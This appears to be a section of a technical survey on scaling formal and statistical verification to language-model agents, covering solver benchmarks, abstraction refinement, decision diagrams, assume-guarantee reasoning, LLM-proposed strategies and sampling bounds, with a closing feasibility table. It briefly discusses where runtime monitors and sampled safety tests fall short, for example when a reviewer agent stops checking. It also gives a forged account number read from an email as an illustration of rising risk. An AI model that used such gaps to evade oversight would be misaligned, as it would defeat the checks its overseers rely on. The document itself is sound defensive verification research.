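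Once a model fits in memory, good solvers usually finish, at least when there is only one decision-maker. *The revised practitioner's guide to MDP model checking algorithms* (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, 2026) compared solvers on 80 benchmark problems with a limit of 15 minutes each. In the model checker Storm, two forms of value iteration with sound stopping rules solved 77 of them without a wrong answer. Standard value iteration was the fastest but gave five wrong answers in Storm and seven in mcsta, another model checker. The best linear-programming solver solved 47 problems, while one that used exact arithmetic solved only a single problem.

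Dantas and colleagues find that existing verified systems for language-model agents handle plans of 5 to 30 actions but cannot handle tasks with 50 to 500 or more. Three tool-use benchmarks used in *Choosing Before Acting* (2026) average between 3.2 and 13.5 calls per task, which is within or below the range these systems handle. Tasks in other benchmarks are much longer. The median is 40 tool calls in the tasks of *Interlock* (2026), 76 in the best runs of *WeaveBench* (2026), where agents switch between graphical programs and the command line, and 121 steps in the computer-use recordings of *AgentHorizon* (2026). In one coding session in *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), the agent took more than 1,000 steps.

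Some of this length comes from errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80. A model therefore has to cover the longer runs that an agent produces in practice as well as the shortest successful one.

The range of 5 to 30 describes the tasks on which researchers have tested their systems, not a mathematical limit. Dantas and colleagues attribute this range to the number of states growing exponentially with the length of the plan, but the growth is exponential only if every history is a separate state. With three possible results per call, 30 calls have about 200 trillion possible histories. A model with 1,000 abstract states and a step counter has only 31,000 states for 30 steps and 501,000 for 500 steps. Long tasks are hard because it is difficult to find a small set of facts that still captures everything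 relevant after hundreds of steps.

*Automata from Agent Traces* appeared in August 2026, after the main literature search by Dantas and colleagues ended in May. It describes a method that extracts compact state machines from agents' traces within milliseconds. On all eight datasets tested, these machines worked better as a memory of past workflows than an existing method did, and they also help predict failures. The result suggests that small models can capture much of what agents do. However, a machine built from traces proves nothing about behaviour missing from those traces, so the method does not extend the range of verified plans.

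### Storing many states at once

A decision diagram stores a function by testing one fact at a time and keeping only one copy of any repeated part. Volk and colleagues report that a diagram with 946 nodes represents all 44,954 transitions of the orchard game.

*Scalable Probabilistic Program Verification via Typed Extended Decision Diagrams* (Basgöze, Batz and colleagues, 2026) extends decision diagrams to programs whose variables can take infinitely many values. In one example, a program goes through a list of numbers and tosses a coin for each positive one, setting a variable x to 0 if the coin lands heads. A list of 20 numbers has 1,048,576 possible combinations of positive and non-positive entries, but the expected final value of x depends only on how many entries are positive. The diagram therefore needs only 210 tests and 21 possible results to represent that value.

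Basgöze and colleagues used the method to verify a network protocol with 25 participants, where the previous limit was 5. They also used a logic solver to remove branches that can never occur, such as one that requires a number to be both below 1 and above 2. In one example, this reduced a diagram from 1,923,612 nodes to 1,723.

The saving depends on many combinations sharing the same probability of harm. If each of the 1,048,576 combinations had a different probability, the diagram would need a separate result for each and would take more space than a plain list. Models learned from logs often have this problem because their estimated frequencies all differ slightly.

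Irregular models can also be slow to load. *UMB* (Andriushchenko, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model checker PRISM reads compact descriptions of models with tens of millions of states in seconds. But PRISM could not read 100,000 states in an hour when given a random model written out state by state in PRISM's language. The paper's binary file format, UMB, avoids this problem, and PRISM, Storm and mcsta all support it.

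### Many identical agents

Suppose the 20 facts are two facts about each of ten identical agents, so that each agent is in one of four conditions. If it doesn't matter which agent is in which condition, the model only has to record how many agents are in each, which reduces 1,048,576 states to 286. This also reduces the number of joint actions. When all ten agents are in the same condition and have three actions each, 59,049 joint actions are reduced to 66, one for each way to divide the agents among the actions.

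A program can also find such redundancy automatically. Bisimulation minimisation merges states from which the same things happen with the same probabilities. In the orchard game, it removed 95% of the states.

A model that only counts agents doesn't track which agent is which, so it can't express the rule that the agent who approves a payment must not be the one who makes it. Counting also requires the agents to be interchangeable, and two language-model agents with different instructions aren't interchangeable.

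Parameterised verification proves a property for any number of agents. One technique is to find a cutoff, a number of agents such that if a property holds for all systems up to that size, it also holds for all larger ones. *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013) uses cutoffs for properties about time and knowledge. *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) checks that a bad state can't be reached, however many agents are built from given templates, which is useful when the number of attackers is unknown. *Synthesizing safe coalition strategies* (2020) is about finding strategies that keep a coalition safe even though its members do not know how many agents are taking part.

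Limits on probability rarely hold for every number of agents. If each agent independently causes harm with probability 0.01, the probability that at least one causes harm is 0.049 with five agents and 0.059 with six. A limit of 0.05 therefore fails at six agents, and any limit below 1 fails with enough agents.

### Starting coarse and adding detail

Abstraction refinement starts with few facts and adds more only where the answer depends on them. In the earlier example, a payment order's account number comes from the customer's record half the time, with a 1% risk of harm, and otherwise from an email, with a 30% risk. Suppose the risk for a new order must be at most 20%.

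1. The first model leaves out where the number came from. To be safe, it lets an opponent choose between the two cases, so the highest risk is 30% and the check fails.
2. The program examines the counterexample, in which every number comes from an email. In the detailed model, only half do, so the counterexample is spurious.
3. The program adds the source of the number to the state and checks again. The risk is now 15.5%, and the requirement holds.

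If the requirement had been 35%, the first model would have been enough to check it. This procedure tests the counterexample against a more detailed model, which may not exist when the coarse model comes from traces, as in ProbGuard. In the worst case, the program also keeps adding facts until it has rebuilt the full model. Another obstacle, noted in *A Lazy Abstraction Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes* (2024), is that most methods for decision processes compute the whole abstract model before choosing what to refine.

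Dantas and colleagues suggest leaving out low-risk actions, such as read-only queries, and adding them back when necessary. This could greatly shorten long tasks. In the main example of *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, an agent took 98 actions in 22 minutes, but only two, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person, changed anything outside. However, reading is not always harmless. After an agent reads a forged account number in an email, its next payment is much more dangerous, even though reading it changed nothing outside.

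A program can also avoid most of the states by exploring only those that matter for the answer. It simulates runs and computes lower and upper bounds only for the states it visits. All other states keep the bounds 0 and 1, so the final bounds are still guaranteed to contain the true value.

*Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms* (2014) reports that this approach visited about a thousandth of the states on average. In *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018), visiting between 1,013 and 4,710 states was enough for a model with 17.7 million. In the same tests, the algorithms had to visit more than half of the roughly 237,000 states in a model of a leader election protocol. The method helps little when the probability is spread over many different runs.

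### Checking the parts separately

A system of ten agents, each with 1,000 private states, has 10<sup>30</sup> states. In assume-guarantee reasoning, the program checks each agent separately against a simplified description of the others. If that description has ten states, each check involves at most 10,000 states.

For example, one check might prove that the reviewer reviews each call with probability at least 0.9, whatever has happened before. A second check can then use this bound instead of the reviewer's full model, and it guarantees the caller the 0.983 computed earlier for such a reviewer.

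*STV+AGR* (2022) applies this idea to coalitions by splitting a coalition's goal into one goal for each member. The main difficulty, according to the paper, is finding the right assumptions. *Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability* (2023) gives two schemes for agents that see only part of the system.

Assumptions that depend on each other can be misleading. Suppose the caller submits an order once the reviewer signals readiness, and the reviewer signals readiness once it has received an order. Each does its part if the other does, but both wait forever. A valid scheme has to rule out such circular assumptions.

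Dantas and colleagues also propose contracts between the segments of a long plan, where each segment guarantees what the next one assumes. When these guarantees are probabilistic, each one has to be very strong. If each of 50 segments succeeds with probability at least 0.99, the proof guarantees only that the whole plan succeeds with probability at least 0.99<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.605. Guaranteeing 0.95 overall requires about 0.999 per segment.

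### Letting a language model propose the strategy

Finding a strategy is often much harder than checking one. For natural strategies, the short lists of rules described earlier, the number of candidates with size up to k is at most proportional to

(p + o)<sup>k²</sup> · a<sup>k</sup>

where p is the number of facts, o the number of logical operators and a the number of actions. With five facts, three operators and three actions, this expression is 3.6 billion for k = 3 and about 23 quadrillion for k = 4.

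Aruta, Malvone and colleagues (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics*, replace the search with a guess:

1. A language model, Qwen3-32B, reads the game and the goal and writes a list of rules for each coalition member.
2. The model checker VITAMIN checks whether these rules achieve the goal whatever the other agents do.
3. If they do not, the language model gets an explanation of the failure and another attempt.

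An older tool that searches all strategies took 0.8 seconds for a game with 6 states and 312.5 seconds for one with 12, and it timed out at 14. The new method took about 70 seconds for 6 states but only about 200 seconds for 50 states with a coalition of 11 agents and k = 100.

Any strategy that VITAMIN accepts is correct, however unreliable the language model is. But if the language model finds nothing, a strategy may still exist. The older tool's search is complete, so if it finishes without finding a strategy, none exists. The new method can prove that no strategy exists only if an ordinary ATL check shows that no strategy of any size works.

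Aruta and colleagues report an accuracy of 92% on 1,411 test cases. In 41 cases, the language model proposed a strategy that VITAMIN rejected. In another 72, it found no strategy, although one existed according to the ATL check. Some of those 72 answers may be correct, because the existing strategies may have been longer than k allowed. The 92% excludes 51 answers that were cut off at 8,192 tokens or were otherwise unreadable, and counting them as failures lowers the accuracy to 89%.

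The whole game also has to fit into the language model's prompt, which limits the method to small games. These games involve no chance, but the same division of labour works for probabilities, as Gross showed with small networks.

*1-2-3-Go! Policy Synthesis for Parameterized Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives another way to avoid searching the large model. Its method learns a decision tree that can choose actions in a model of any size from the same family, such as a protocol with any number of participants. If the large model is too big to build, the only practical way to find out how well the tree performs is to run it.

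### Estimating from samples

Statistical model checking runs the system many times and counts how often the requirement holds. The number of runs depends on the required precision and not on the number of states. By Hoeffding's bound, an estimate is within ε of the true probability with confidence 1 − δ after

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

independent runs. For ε = 0.01 and 95% confidence, this is ln(40)/0.0002, or 18,445 runs. Halving ε to 0.005 takes four times as many.

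The bound is conservative because it must hold for every possible probability. A standard approximation gives about 9,600 runs if the true probability is 0.5 and about 380 if it is 0.01. *Statistically Model Checking PCTL Specifications on Markov Decision Processes via Reinforcement Learning* (2020) allowed for errors in 5% of its tests, but every test gave the correct answer.

A precision of 0.01 is too coarse for rare harms. Showing with 95% confidence that harm occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs requires n runs without a failure, where 0.9999<sup>n</sup> ≤ 0.05. The smallest such n is 29,956, and a test that tolerates one failure needs about 47,400 runs. Runs in *Interlock* averaged 84,293 tokens, so 29,956 runs of that length would use about 2.5 billion tokens. If the runs take place in a simulated environment to avoid real damage, the result also depends on how realistic the simulation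 is.

Sampling evaluates one fixed strategy in one environment, which includes the other agents. If the reviewer checks most calls during the test, the estimate doesn't cover what happens when the reviewer stops checking. To find out what a coalition can guarantee against every opponent, a tester would have to try every strategy of the coalition against every reply.

Some methods combine sampling with a search for the best choices. *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (2019) estimates the result of each action in each state and uses these estimates to bound the value. In a model with 498 states, the bounds were 0.548 and 0.556. In one with 83,153 states, they were still 0 and 1 at the end of the test, so sampling had not narrowed the range at all. When the algorithm was also given the number of possible outcomes of each action, the bounds for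 the same model narrowed to 0.497 and 0.503.

### Which questions are feasible at which size

The sizes below come from published tests, and a different model of the same size can be much easier or harder.

| Question | Size or effort | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Does the next tool call break a rule? | runs of any length | the rule uses only facts that the monitor can observe |
| Does every path through a workflow obey a rule? | 5,000 graph nodes in under a second (Agentproof) | the workflow is fixed in advance |
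| What is the best probability for one decision-maker? | 17.7 million states | only a few thousand states matter |
| What can a coalition guarantee against hostile opponents? | hundreds of thousands of states in two hours (PRISM-games) | agents see the whole state |
| What happens in equilibrium? | tens of thousands of states in two hours (PRISM-games) | agents see the whole state |
| What can a coalition guarantee within a hard budget? | 13 agents and 7,560 combinations of state and budget in four hours (pRB-ATL prototype) | the program lists every joint action |
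| Is there a short list of rules that always works? | 12 states with a complete search, 50 with a language model | no chance is involved, and a failed guess proves nothing |
| How often does this agent fail here, to within 0.01? | 18,445 runs, for any number of states | one strategy and one environment |
| Does this agent cause harm here in fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs? | 29,956 runs without a failure, for any number of states | one strategy and one environment |
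| What can three or more agents force if they see different parts of the system and remember everything? | no general algorithm at any size | solvable in special cases, such as hierarchical observation without chance |
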